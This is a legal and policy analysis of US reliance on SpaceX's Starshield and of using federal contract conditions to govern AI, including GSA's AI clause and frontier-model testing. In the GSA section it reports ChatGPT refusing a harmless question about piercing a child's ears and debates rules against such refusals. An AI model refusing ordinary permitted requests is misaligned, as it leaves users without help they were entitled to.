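In December 2024 the Pentagon extended Starshield access to 2,500 terminals already in Ukraine, giving them an encrypted signal that is harder to jam or hack. Another 500 had access before, so two contracts now covered 3,000 terminals, as Bloomberg Government reported in *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine's Access to Starshield* (2024).

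The ordering arrangements show who may buy Starshield, but not who can change its settings or what SpaceX may refuse to do. Primary Ignition therefore goes too far when it infers from them that the executive branch alone decides whether the service is on or off. Kendall wanted future agreements to be more explicit about use in war, but the public cannot check whether the Starshield contracts are more explicit.

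### Who owns Starlink and Starshield

Musk said in March 2026 that the US government operates Starshield, and in October that it owns and controls the system. Both statements oversimplify, because SpaceX uses the name for a service that runs over ordinary Starlink satellites and also for a separate group of satellites. A person familiar with the system told Jeans that Starshield terminals can connect to either set of satellites.

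| Part | Who owns it | Who sets the limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial Starlink | SpaceX | SpaceX, through its terms of service |
| Starshield service over Starlink satellites | SpaceX owns the satellites and the Pentagon buys the service | Unpublished contracts; Musk says the US government decides |
| Dedicated Starshield satellites | The US government has bought some | Probably the agencies that bought them |

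The government's purchases include communications satellites for missile warning and a spy constellation for the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), according to *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. A letter from Senator Shaheen's office (2024) put SpaceX's classified contract with the NRO at $1.8 billion. But the Reuters story describes the Starlink constellation as Starshield's "backbone". If a drone's signal passes through SpaceX's satellites, the company can physically interrupt it, even if the contract doesn't allow it.

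SpaceX can also choose quite precisely whom to cut off. In February 2026 it stopped Russian forces from using Starlink in Ukraine. Since then, commercial terminals there have had a speed limit of 70 to 90 km/h, and drones that need a satellite link have had to use Starshield, according to a presidential adviser and a volunteer quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *Україна фізично не може використовувати комерційний Starlink для далекобійних ударів*.

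### The price of guiding a drone

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The American weapons included LUCAS, a cheap drone that circles over a target area before diving and exploding. The next day Musk replied on X to a picture of one that appeared to have a Starlink terminal. He wrote that using a terminal for weapons violated commercial Starlink's terms of service, and that the company shut down such use when it was discovered. A Pentagon official denied any violation of the department's agreement with SpaceX.

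Both could have been right. Musk was citing the rules for commercial customers, but the Pentagon had its own Starshield agreement. If the drones were using Starshield, the commercial ban on weapons did not apply, though SpaceX could still argue that the Pentagon had bought the wrong subscription.

SpaceX made that argument within weeks, according to Jeans, who relied on Pentagon documents and interviews with five people. The military was paying about $5,000 a month for each terminal, a rate meant for use on land. SpaceX thought the drones belonged in its aviation tier, which cost about $25,000. Pentagon officials replied that the aviation price was designed for aircraft, and that an attack drone used its connection for only minutes or hours. But they agreed to pay as they stepped up the strikes on Iran. Jeans reported that this almost doubled the cost of each drone, which had been about $30,000.

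After Reuters published the story, Musk called it "false" without saying which part. He added that someone had improperly used civilian Starlink for military purposes, and he blamed "the company", which he did not name, rather than the Pentagon. The drone's manufacturer, Spektreworks, referred questions to the Pentagon, whose spokesman also called the story wrong without giving details.

According to Paoletto's *Iran Used Elon Musk's Starlink to Attack US Forces*, the Washington Post reported in November that Musk had learned in early March that the military was flying one-way drones on a cheaper Starshield plan meant for ground operations. This supports the Reuters account of a dispute over subscriptions and is hard to reconcile with Musk's suggestion that the problem was civilian Starlink. Reuters and the Post both used anonymous sources, and some of them may have been the same people.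 Reuters is still the main source for the claim that the Pentagon accepted the higher fee.

If the Pentagon did accept the higher rate, it did so because going without the drones in the middle of a bombing campaign would have been much worse. For 1,000 drones, each with a month's service, the higher rate would add $20 million to the bill, which is a lot for a few hours of connection. Jeans does not report that SpaceX threatened to cut the drones off, and it did not need to, because both sides knew the Pentagon had no other supplier.

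The Pentagon reopened the question during a ceasefire in April, when it needed the drones less. It was also considering 3,500 more Starshield subscriptions, 100 of them in the aviation tier. At the two disputed rates, these would cost about $234 million a year, though the price under discussion was not known. SpaceX separately proposed charging up to $500 million to set up a mobile phone service for Iranian citizens and $100 million a month to run it, for a first-year total of up to $1.7 billion. Reuters could not establish whether the Pentagon agreed.

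SpaceX gets about 20 per cent of its revenue from the US government, so losing all of that business would hurt. But the analyst Clayton Swope told Reuters that the company had the government "over the barrel", because it also has a large commercial market. Other shareholders are unlikely to restrain Musk if he takes a hard line. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its 2026 share sale, he can elect the whole board as long as he holds a majority of the votes.

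### Ukraine's request and the October speed limits

In 2026 Ukraine again asked to use Starlink where Musk had not allowed it. On 28 July President Volodymyr Zelenskyy asked President Donald Trump to help get permission to use it for strikes inside Russia. The proposal covered drones flying up to 200 km beyond the border, far enough to reach ballistic missile launchers, according to The Irish Times (2026). Kyiv hoped the limit would make it easier for Musk to agree. Trump did not commit himself, as Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley (2026) reported in *Moscow views SpaceX's Starlink as a grave threat*.

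By the end of August, Ukraine had not received approval to use Starlink for strikes on Russia. The Financial Times reported that Musk was open to the idea if the White House approved, but three sources told the Kyiv Independent that he still opposed it as an escalation. A Ukrainian official said that Musk's representatives called it the administration's decision, while the administration indicated that it was SpaceX's (The Kyiv Independent's *Musk opposes allowing Ukraine to use Starlink for strikes on Russia*). In late October, Starlink still did not work over Russia.

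By then Ukraine had also lost some of its existing service. In mid-October its Starshield terminals stopped working properly on fast-moving drones, including interceptors that shoot down Russian attack drones. Ukrainian officials said they had received no warning. Service soon returned at speeds of up to 160 km/h, but that speed limit stayed in place until 24 October. Trump had been pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries.

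Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House. Trump denied giving one, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth denied that the Pentagon had. Musk said that any limits on Starshield were up to the US military or the president. However, the Telegraph reported that Musk had suggested the restriction to Trump, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump told him on 21 October to lift it, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Pentagon watchdog rejects bipartisan plea to investigate Starlink disruption, AP reports*.

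Musk then acknowledged that SpaceX had slowed commercial Starlink in Ukraine, and accused the Ukrainian military of breaking Starlink's terms of service by using it for offensive strikes. Ukrainian officials replied that the existing speed limit made such use impossible (Associated Press' *Ukraine Disputes Elon Musk's Claim That Its Military Violated Starlink's Terms* (2026)). Even if Musk was right about the commercial terminals, their terms of service would not explain the limits on Starshield.

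The reports are more consistent with SpaceX carrying out a White House order than with SpaceX acting alone, but they do not settle the matter. If the White House gave the order, the contracts let it pressure an ally privately. Ukraine probably could not enforce the contracts, because the Pentagon was the customer, and senators had no copy of an order to examine. Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, and noted that the Space Force administered at least some of the contracts (Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Tillis Lead Bipartisan Senators in Calling for Department of Defense Inspector* (2026)).

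The Pentagon inspector general declined to investigate the Starlink disruption in Ukraine because he considered it a contractual matter for the Air Force and Space Force, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). That left the inquiry to the two services responsible for the contract. After another restriction on 12 November, Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons told Musk to preserve SpaceX's records and confirm by the end of the month that he had. No subpoena backed their letter, but Democrats were due to take control of the Senate in January and planned investigations (YAC News' *Senate Democrats demand Elon Musk preserve SpaceX records* (2026)).

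### A second supplier

The Space Force office that buys Starshield says it is looking for competitors. OneWeb and Amazon Leo are building networks, but both are far smaller than Starlink. The Pentagon would have to pay both SpaceX and a second company for years before the second could replace SpaceX. It would also have to adapt its equipment. More than a dozen drone systems were using Starshield terminals when the Iran war began.

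A second supplier would be worth some of that expense even if the Pentagon rarely used it. SpaceX would find it harder to ask five times the price if the Pentagon could move some of its drones to another network within weeks. A backup would also help during technical failures, such as the global Starlink outage in 2025 that disconnected unmanned Navy boats during tests.

The Pentagon already limits SpaceX's role where it has other suppliers. In August 2026 it gave contracts for aircraft-tracking satellites to three smaller companies, including Rocket Lab, to reduce its reliance on SpaceX (Novelly, *Officials hedge SpaceX aircraft-tracking satellite bet with three smaller company contracts*, 2026). SpaceX also lost its part in developing control software for Golden Dome, a planned missile shield, after missing performance targets (El Español, *El Pentágono deja a SpaceX fuera del software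 que controlará los satélites*, 2026). The Pentagon could drop SpaceX because other contractors were working on the same software.

### Government-owned satellites

A government that owns a satellite does not need a supplier's permission to use it. In May 2026 the Space Force awarded SpaceX $2.3 billion to build the backbone of a military communications network, with a working prototype due by the end of 2027, according to finanzen.at. The award is more than 30 times the value of the 2023 Starshield contract, but that contract only paid for the use of an existing network.

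If the government owned the satellites, it would no longer face disputes over subscription tiers and terms of service, but it would still depend on SpaceX to build them, and probably to fix their software and replace them. The Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, has been building a separate network with other manufacturers. In June 2025 the Space Force was studying alternatives to that network's communications satellites, according to Albon's *Space Force rethinking plans for proliferated satellite communications* (2025).

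The agency also needs rockets, so even if the government buys its own satellites to avoid relying on SpaceX, it may still need the company to launch them. SpaceX accounted for 85 per cent of American launches in 2025 and plans to replace its Falcon 9 with a larger rocket that many military satellites were not designed to fit. The Space Force recently tried to book three launches, two of them for the agency, but SpaceX declined and no other company offered to take them, according to a Politico report relayed in Boggioni's *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program* (2026). One rival's rocket had booster problems, and another rival's had exploded on its only Florida launchpad. A senior Space Force official played down the concern.

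Ukraine has started to look for an alternative to Starlink, but the system it is exploring would not help it soon. After the October restrictions, the Finnish satellite company Iceye announced that it would explore an independent Ukrainian communications system with Nokia and Ukraine's defence ministry, according to LB.ua.

### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The fastest remedy is an order under Title I of the Defense Production Act, which backs the airlines' contracts. The Pentagon routinely gives its purchases a priority rating under the Act. A company that receives a rated order generally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject it, depending on the rating, and may reject it only on limited grounds. The government pays little beyond the price of the service.

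Courts rarely order a company to carry out a contract, but under the Act the government can ask for an injunction requiring the supplier to comply. The criminal penalty alone would not deter SpaceX. The maximum fine is $10,000, less than half of one month's aviation fee for a single drone, although a wilful violator can also be imprisoned for up to a year.

A priority order would have helped much less in the dispute over price. The Commerce Department's rules forbid suppliers from charging more for a priority order than for a comparable ordinary one, but SpaceX and the Pentagon disagreed about what was comparable: SpaceX would have cited orders for aircraft, and the Pentagon orders for ground vehicles. The Pentagon might have won, but probably not before it needed the drones.

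A supplier may also reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. SpaceX could argue that its ban on weapons is one of those terms. The argument would be reasonable for commercial Starlink, which it sells to households, but weak for Starshield, which it sells to armed forces. The question of whether the Act can override a supplier's limits on use also arose when the Pentagon threatened to invoke it against the AI developer Anthropic.

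The Act's definition of national defence includes military assistance to foreign countries, so a president could have tried to use it in 2022 to obtain coverage near Crimea. The president would then have been openly responsible for helping Ukraine attack the Russian fleet. In October 2026, Ukraine may have needed protection from Starshield's customer, the US government. If the White House ordered the limits on Starshield, the Act would not have helped Ukraine, because it gives its powers to the president.

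## Conditions on federal contractors: what a president may impose without a new statute

Companies want federal contracts and will accept conditions to get them, so a president rarely needs the Defense Production Act to get a company to take one. Presidents usually impose these conditions under the 1949 Procurement Act. Courts agree that a condition must be connected to better purchasing, but disagree about how closely. Their disagreement matters for AI because a president could make a safety test a condition of selling to the government even if Congress never required the test.

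### The economy and efficiency standard

The Act followed the recommendations of a commission that wanted to modernise federal purchasing. It created the General Services Administration (GSA), now the main buying agency for civilian departments, and let the president issue the policies and directives he thinks necessary to carry it out. Its declared aim is an "economical and efficient system" for procurement. It doesn't list the conditions a president may impose on contractors, so the government has to explain how each condition serves that aim.

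In 1971, a federal appeals court accepted one such explanation for requiring bidders on certain construction contracts to submit plans for hiring minority workers. The court reasoned that a supplier who excludes these workers has fewer people to choose from, which over time raises the government's costs and delays its projects.

In November 1978, President Jimmy Carter asked companies and workers across the economy to follow voluntary limits on wage and price increases to curb inflation. Wages were to rise by no more than 7 per cent a year, and each company's prices were to rise half a percentage point more slowly than they had recently. A company with a federal contract worth more than $5 million had to certify that it was complying. If it broke the limits, it could lose the contract and become ineligible for others. The condition covered about $50 billion of government purchases.

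Labour unions sued, and *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979) became the leading case on the Act. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the programme by six votes to three. Chief Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that "economy" and "efficiency" were not narrow terms and included price, quality, suitability and availability. A condition is lawful if it has a "sufficiently close nexus" with economy and efficiency.

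The lower court had worried that the government would pay more if it turned away the cheapest bidder for breaking the limits. Wright answered that the government negotiated many of its contracts, so the limits would hold down its prices directly, and that lower inflation would make later purchases cheaper too. In an invented example, the limits cut prices by 0.5 per cent across $50 billion of contracts, saving the government $250 million. Rejecting the cheapest bidder on $1 billion of those contracts and paying 5 per cent more costs it $50 million, so it still saves $200 million overall.

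Wright did not require the government to prove such figures. He found no reason to reject the president's conclusion that the savings would exceed the costs, but added that the ruling was not "a blank check". Some scholars thought the ruling came close to giving the president one. A Justice Department opinion reproduced on the Medical and Public Health Law Site quotes a 1984 article that said one could easily read the Act as authorising only "relatively modest housekeeping regulations".

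The unions also pointed out that the law behind the voluntary limits contained a disclaimer that nothing in it authorised mandatory wage or price controls. Wright answered that the condition was not mandatory, because nobody has a right to a government contract and a company that disliked the terms could sell elsewhere. He also answered that the disclaimer restricted only the law that contained it, whereas the condition rested on the Procurement Act. This second answer matters for AI because the 2026 executive order on testing AI models contains a similar disclaimer.

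In *Liberty Mutual v. Friedman* (1981), one of the cases in the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose* (2012), the Labor Department tried to apply the government's affirmative action rules to an insurer that sold workers' compensation policies to federal contractors, treating it as a subcontractor. An appeals court refused to apply the rules because any effect of the insurer's hiring on the price of federal contracts was too remote. Officials who want to regulate a contractor's suppliers therefore need a separate reason to think that this will improve federal purchasing.

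### A condition cannot override another statute

In March 1995 President Bill Clinton barred agencies from giving contracts over $100,000 to employers that permanently replaced workers during a lawful strike. Clinton argued in the order that hiring permanent replacements makes strikes longer and deprives the employer of its most experienced staff, so the government gets worse service. Congress had considered but not passed a general ban on permanent replacements in 1993. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996), federal contractors and subcontractors employed about 26 million people, 22 per cent of the labour force, so the order would have achieved much of what the failed bill proposed.

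The court struck the order down because it conflicted with federal labour law, which lets employers hire permanent replacements for strikers. The government had defended the order as a customer's choice about whom to buy from, but the court treated it as regulation because the order was meant to change the balance of power between employers and unions in general.

The government asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, citing a section of the Procurement Act that called the powers under the Act "paramount" to those under any other law. In its May 1996 ruling on that request, *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Reich*, the court called the government's reading "quite far-fetched" because it would let a president issue purchasing orders as if no other statute existed. The court also distinguished Clinton's order, which was aimed only at bargaining, from Carter's wage limits, which applied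 to every contractor, with or without a union, and affected bargaining only incidentally.

The 1996 decision also made presidential orders easier to challenge. The government had argued that courts could not review the order because the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. The court held that it could review the order because the Secretary of Labor had to carry it out.

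The D.C. Circuit (2003) upheld an order from President George W. Bush that required contractors to tell workers about their right not to pay for some union activities. But it rejected the government's suggestion that judges should be more lenient with contract conditions because firms can do business elsewhere. In labour law, at least, the usual limits apply whenever the government uses its purchases to regulate.

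### Vaccines and wages

In September 2021 President Joe Biden required many federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated against Covid. The government's economic argument was that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, so contractors would finish more work on time.

Three appeals courts thought the order probably exceeded the president's power. The Sixth Circuit, in Kentucky's case, held that the Act lets a president improve the government's own purchasing system, but not the health of contractors' workers. The Fifth Circuit, in Louisiana's case, worried that the government's argument set no limit on the president's power, because a president could also order contractors' employees to lose weight. It applied the major questions doctrine, which requires officials to have clear permission from Congress before claiming a power of great economic and political importance. The Eleventh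 Circuit reached the same result in a case led by Georgia.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed and upheld the order in April 2023. Biden repealed the order the following month, and the court later vacated its decision. The other three rulings still stand, but they were preliminary and protected only the states and groups that had sued.

A second dispute concerned Biden's order raising the minimum wage on federal contracts to $15 an hour. A divided Tenth Circuit panel found that the order was sufficiently linked to economy and efficiency and was probably lawful, according to Jackson Lewis' *Tenth Circuit Upholds Court's Refusal to Enjoin Federal Contractor Minimum Wage Hike*. One challenger, a company that held a permit to operate on federal land but sold nothing to the government, complained that the ruling gave the president a free-standing power over any business the government deals with. The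 Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal in January 2025, which left the ruling in force but did not decide whether it was correct (Atkinson, 2025, *Justices Cement Biden's $15 Federal Contractor Wage Rule for Now*).

The Ninth Circuit disagreed in November 2024, reading "economical and efficient" as a statement of the Act's purpose that gave the president no power to set wages. Three months later the Fifth Circuit upheld the wage order. According to Inside Government Contracts' *Fifth Circuit Adds New Wrinkle to Ongoing Fight* (2025), the court found the Act clear and refused to apply the major questions doctrine to the government's "proprietary" authority, meaning its power as a buyer. The same court had used that doctrine against the vaccine order. The two results are easier to reconcile given the difference between the conditions, since a wage rule affects what a contractor pays for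 federal work, while a vaccination cannot be undone outside work.

Donald Trump was president by then, and his administration had signalled that, to preserve presidential authority over contracts, it would keep defending Biden's order, according to Mondaq's *Uncertainty for Federal Contractors*. But Trump repealed the order in March 2025. The Fifth Circuit then vacated its opinion and the trial court's judgment because nothing was left to decide, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Texas v. Biden* records. The repeal also removed the order at issue in the Ninth Circuit, so that decision's later history is worth checking before citing it.

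| Condition | Court and year | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage and price limits | D.C. Circuit, 1979 | Lawful | Stands |
| No permanent replacement of strikers | D.C. Circuit, 1996 | Unlawful | Stands |
| Vaccination | Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits, 2022–23 | Probably unlawful | Stand as preliminary rulings |
| Vaccination | Ninth Circuit, 2023 | Lawful | Vacated |
| $15 minimum wage | Tenth Circuit, 2024 | Probably lawful | Stands |
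| $15 minimum wage | Ninth Circuit, 2024 | Unlawful | President repealed the order in 2025 |
| $15 minimum wage | Fifth Circuit, 2025 | Lawful | Vacated |

A president who wants to impose a new condition has good legal support in the D.C. and Tenth Circuits and much less elsewhere. Challengers can often choose where to sue and would probably avoid the D.C. Circuit.

### Speech outside the contract

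The First Amendment restricts conditions even if they would save money. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a law that funded groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad only if they had a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups objected that such a policy would alienate the people they were trying to help.

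The court struck down the condition by six votes to two. It held that Congress may decide what federal money pays for, and could forbid a group to spend it on promoting prostitution, but that Congress may not use the money to control what the group says outside the funded programme. A group that had to adopt the government's opinion as its own could not set that opinion aside when it spoke on its own time and with its own money.

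That case concerned grants that Congress had authorised by statute, but contractors have similar protection. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled in the case of a Kansas rubbish collector who said he had lost his county contract because he criticised the county's leaders. It held that a government generally may not end a contract in retaliation for speech, although courts must also consider the government's interests as a customer.

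Lawsuits over diversity programmes have tested the distinction between speech inside and outside a contract. In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to make contractors and grant recipients certify that they run no diversity programmes that violate anti-discrimination law, and agree that complying with that law is "material" to payment. This agreement makes it easier to sue them under the False Claims Act, which lets the government, or a whistleblower acting for it, seek triple damages for false claims.

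In April 2025 a federal judge in Chicago stopped the Labor Department from enforcing the certification requirement against a non-profit that trains women for construction jobs. The certification covered all the group's programmes, including those without federal money, and the government had not made clear which programmes it considered illegal. In February 2026 the Fourth Circuit vacated a Maryland judge's broader injunction, reasoning that a promise to obey existing law does not, on its face, restrict lawful speech. The ruling leaves room for a later challenge if officials treat lawful programmes as violations. A more specific clause for contractors followed in 2026. Tillipman (2026) reports in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the certification regime has triggered litigation over what the government can demand as a condition of doing business with it.

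For an AI company, the distinction would probably be between the model it sells to an agency and its public position on AI. An agency may require the model to summarise documents accurately, just as it may specify the contents of a report it commissions. It would have much more trouble defending a clause requiring the company to endorse the government's AI policy.

### GSA's draft AI clause

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) released *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause for contracts that buy AI. It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. Its terms would also have overridden the supplier's policies and commercial agreements. An "any lawful use" clause like this one lets the government use an AI system for every lawful purpose, even those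 the supplier's policy prohibits. For example, an agency could have used a model for legal surveillance that its developer had banned.

A separate rule prohibited the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but did not require the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This exception was hard to apply. Tillipman (2026) points out in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* that some refusals come from a model's training and others from filters or instructions around it, and that it is not always possible to tell them apart.

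Tillipman gives the example of asking ChatGPT whether a needle or a device was better for piercing a child's ears. ChatGPT refused to answer, probably because of a health and safety rule. A supplier may have such a rule because the model gives confident wrong answers to medical questions. Without the rule, the model might violate the draft's separate requirement for truthful answers. The draft did not specify who would pay if an agency relied on a wrong answer that the rule would have blocked.

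The draft made the main contractor responsible for every firm that provided, operated or licensed the AI system, even if that firm was not a subcontractor, which was broader than an ordinary flow-down clause. A small company selling the government a document-analysis tool built on Anthropic's Claude would have had to answer for Anthropic's compliance, even if it was one of thousands of customers on Anthropic's standard terms. The company could also have faced a False Claims Act suit over something it had no means of checking.

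Industry and civil-liberties groups objected. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that the draft could seriously hinder the government's adoption of AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Warns GSA Any Lawful Use AI Procurement Stipulation Poses Grave Risks*. The digital-rights group EFF argued that "lawful" was a weak limit because the government interprets surveillance law loosely. It also argued that the refusal rule would force companies to disable safeguards they considered necessary.

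In June the General Services Administration (GSA) retreated, asking for comments on a new draft in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The draft dropped the "any lawful use" licence. It would let agencies use a model only for the purposes and scope of work in the contract, and only with its commercially available features, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also replaced a ban on foreign AI components with a duty to "maximize" the use of American models.

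GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. It covers purchases in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a "material feature" and handles government data directly. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause does not apply to contractors that use such a model only in their own back office. Its requirements now flow down to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or operating the system. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that a contractor that builds on someone else's model may still have to meet requirements it does not control.

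FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* and MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describe the final clause without mentioning a rule against refusals. That omission and the June limit to commercially available features suggest GSA dropped the rule. The clause still overrides the supplier's commercial agreements, and the government may now suspend use of a model at any time. The government also keeps a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'*, Corynne McSherry of EFF objects that people will disagree about what this phrase means.

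The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from the usual purchasing regulations for a whole category of contracts. GSA promises a formal rulemaking with public comment, but the deviation remains in force until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a regulation. GSA can also add the clause to existing contracts, and plans to use mass modifications to add it to its large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts.

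Most of the final clause would easily satisfy the economy and efficiency standard, because a buyer gets better value when it protects its data and can switch suppliers. The "any lawful use" licence would probably have satisfied it too, since it concerned what the government could do with something it had bought. The developers' ability to refuse to sell protected them better than the standard did.

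### Voluntary testing under the June 2026 order

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, the most capable AI systems. It created a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of what it can do, particularly in cyberattacks.

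The White House shortened the access period from 90 days after technology leaders objected and a planned signing ceremony fell through. Some of these leaders feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing, so the signed order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

Under the reasoning in *Kahn*, this disclaimer would not prevent the government from making the tests a condition of its contracts, because the disclaimer covers only its own section and the president would rely on the Procurement Act. A court could also say, as Wright did, that a company remains free to skip the tests and do without the contract.

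The government already had a civilian testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI and its predecessor have had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, when CAISI reported more than 40 completed assessments. A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing results while they carried out the order.

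OpenAI promised to comply within days, and Anthropic also welcomed the order. They did so partly because the rules did not exist yet and cooperative companies would help write them. Tillipman adds that the big developers want more federal business and had just watched the Pentagon label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), issued within days of the order, puts more direct pressure on suppliers. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to terminate contracts, where lawful, with firms that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. The directive also covers contracts on which such a firm is only a subcontractor, so a large defence company may have to choose between its AI supplier and its own contract.

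The words "where lawful" leave the limits on retaliation in place. An agency could end a contract because the supplier had repeatedly withheld a promised service, but not simply because the supplier's chief executive had criticised the policy in a newspaper. These motives may be hard to tell apart in practice, and because most agencies can terminate for convenience, the supplier would have to prove the real one.

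### Three routes to a purchasing requirement

Tillipman describes three ways the voluntary tests could become a requirement for selling AI to the government. The most open is a statute. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. It does not regulate private sales, but many suppliers found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to keep separate versions, and other buyers began asking for the same paperwork. Congress has not passed a similar law on frontier testing.

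The executive branch can also act formally by itself. The president issues an order, the White House budget office tells agencies how to apply it, and the agencies put the result into their contracts. The executive branch has already done this with the 2025 order against "woke AI". The Department of Energy made compliance "material" to eligibility for award and payment, warned that it might terminate contracts over violations, and required subcontractors at every level to accept the same clause. The president could require tests in the same way, and companies could challenge that order under the Procurement Act cases.

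The least visible route, which needs no general rule, is for an official buying an AI service to give credit to bidders whose models have been through the government's testing process. Suppose an agency scores bids out of 100 and reserves 10 points for this. A company that skipped the process can score at most 90, so it loses to a tested rival with 91 even if its product is better in every other respect. Testing is still optional, but few companies would choose to start 10 points behind. The agency can later make testing a minimum condition.

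The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) began in 2011 as budget-office guidance on how agencies should check the security of cloud services. Agencies did not want to repeat the same technical work for each purchase, so a FedRAMP authorisation soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to them. Congress did not put the programme into law until 2022.

Agencies have the same reason to rely on central testing of AI, because few of them can tell whether a new model could break into a power company's network. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to support GSA's platform for testing and adopting AI. But a FedRAMP authorisation means that a service has met a security baseline, whereas the NSA's designation marks a model as dangerous enough to need special handling. An agency could sensibly reward a company for taking part in the tests, but it would make little sense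 to reward it for receiving the designation.

FedRAMP also shows that the change is not automatic or quick. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors grew out of a 2010 order on handling sensitive information. Industry lobbying narrowed the certification and delayed it for years, and AI developers have at least as much ability to resist.

### Safety review as a condition of contracts

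Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had criticised GSA's draft, wanted the government to impose the requirement openly. In May 2026, before the executive order, it urged the administration to check new frontier models from the larger developers for their ability to assist cyberattacks and weapons development, and to make passing a condition of eligibility for government contracts (Reuters, *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, 2026). The White House was then deciding how to respond to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could make complex cyberattacks easier.

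Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended choosing developers for review instead of individual models. A system's abilities now depend on the underlying model, the software around it and the computing power it uses, so a rule about one model could fail to cover what a developer's finished system can do.

Extending a testing condition to models that the developer sells only to private customers is sensible as safety policy, but it makes the condition harder to defend in court. Testing a model that an agency is buying is clearly linked to good purchasing, because a model that leaks data or can be turned against the agency is a bad purchase. For models sold only to private customers, the government has to argue that reviewing them saves it money indirectly. It might say that criminals could use an unsafe commercial model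 to attack federal systems, and that repairing the damage would cost more than the reviews.

*Kahn* supports this argument, because Wright counted the savings the government would make if inflation fell across the whole economy. The courts that blocked the vaccine order would probably be less receptive, and would ask whether Congress had clearly let the president use purchasing rules to supervise the release of a new technology. The administration could reduce the legal risk by limiting the condition to models that agencies buy and close variants of them, but it would lose some of the safety benefit, since a developer could keep its most dangerous model out of federal contracts.

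### Secrecy, reversal and companies outside the market

Developers and the public cannot see the standard that decides which models are covered. The test questions should stay secret, because developers could train their models to pass them. Tillipman accepts this but argues that the government could still publish the general method and classify only the details of threats. She would also return the public standard to CAISI and let accredited outside firms do some of the testing. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* objects that the government is regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria".

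A company that loses business because of the classified test has little recourse. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, and developers have no guaranteed access to the government's assessment. A losing bidder can challenge the visible parts of a purchase, such as the scoring rules, but may never get to challenge the secret judgment behind them. Under *Reich*, companies can sue the officials who carry out a presidential order, which helps if those officials have issued a regulation, but much less if hundreds of purchasing officers each give a few extra points to tested models.

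A later president can also cancel a condition that rests only on an executive order. The vaccine order lasted about 20 months and the $15 wage order less than four years, but President Lyndon Johnson's 1965 order on equal employment by contractors lasted almost 60 years, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Conditions seem to last longer once agencies have built offices and routines around them, and FedRAMP became harder still to cancel when Congress wrote it into law. A testing requirement with a classified standard and no permanent civilian staff would be easier to abandon.

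The most serious weakness of contract conditions for AI safety is that a company can decline to sell to the government. Tillipman notes that federal contracts make up only a small fraction of the leading AI companies' revenue. Suppose a developer makes $200 million a year in profit from federal work. If a required review would delay a major release by a month and cost the developer $300 million, it would do better to give up the contracts. If the government can run its tests while the developer finishes its own, the delay may cost almost nothing, and the developer will probably agree. Contracts are therefore better suited to getting cooperation that costs a developer little than to stopping a profitable release.

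The government may also be unwilling to exclude a developer whose model it needs. Carter's programme allowed a waiver where a product was essential to national security or public safety and no other supplier was available. A similar exception for AI would probably benefit the companies with the most capable models, the same companies a safety review is mainly meant to cover.

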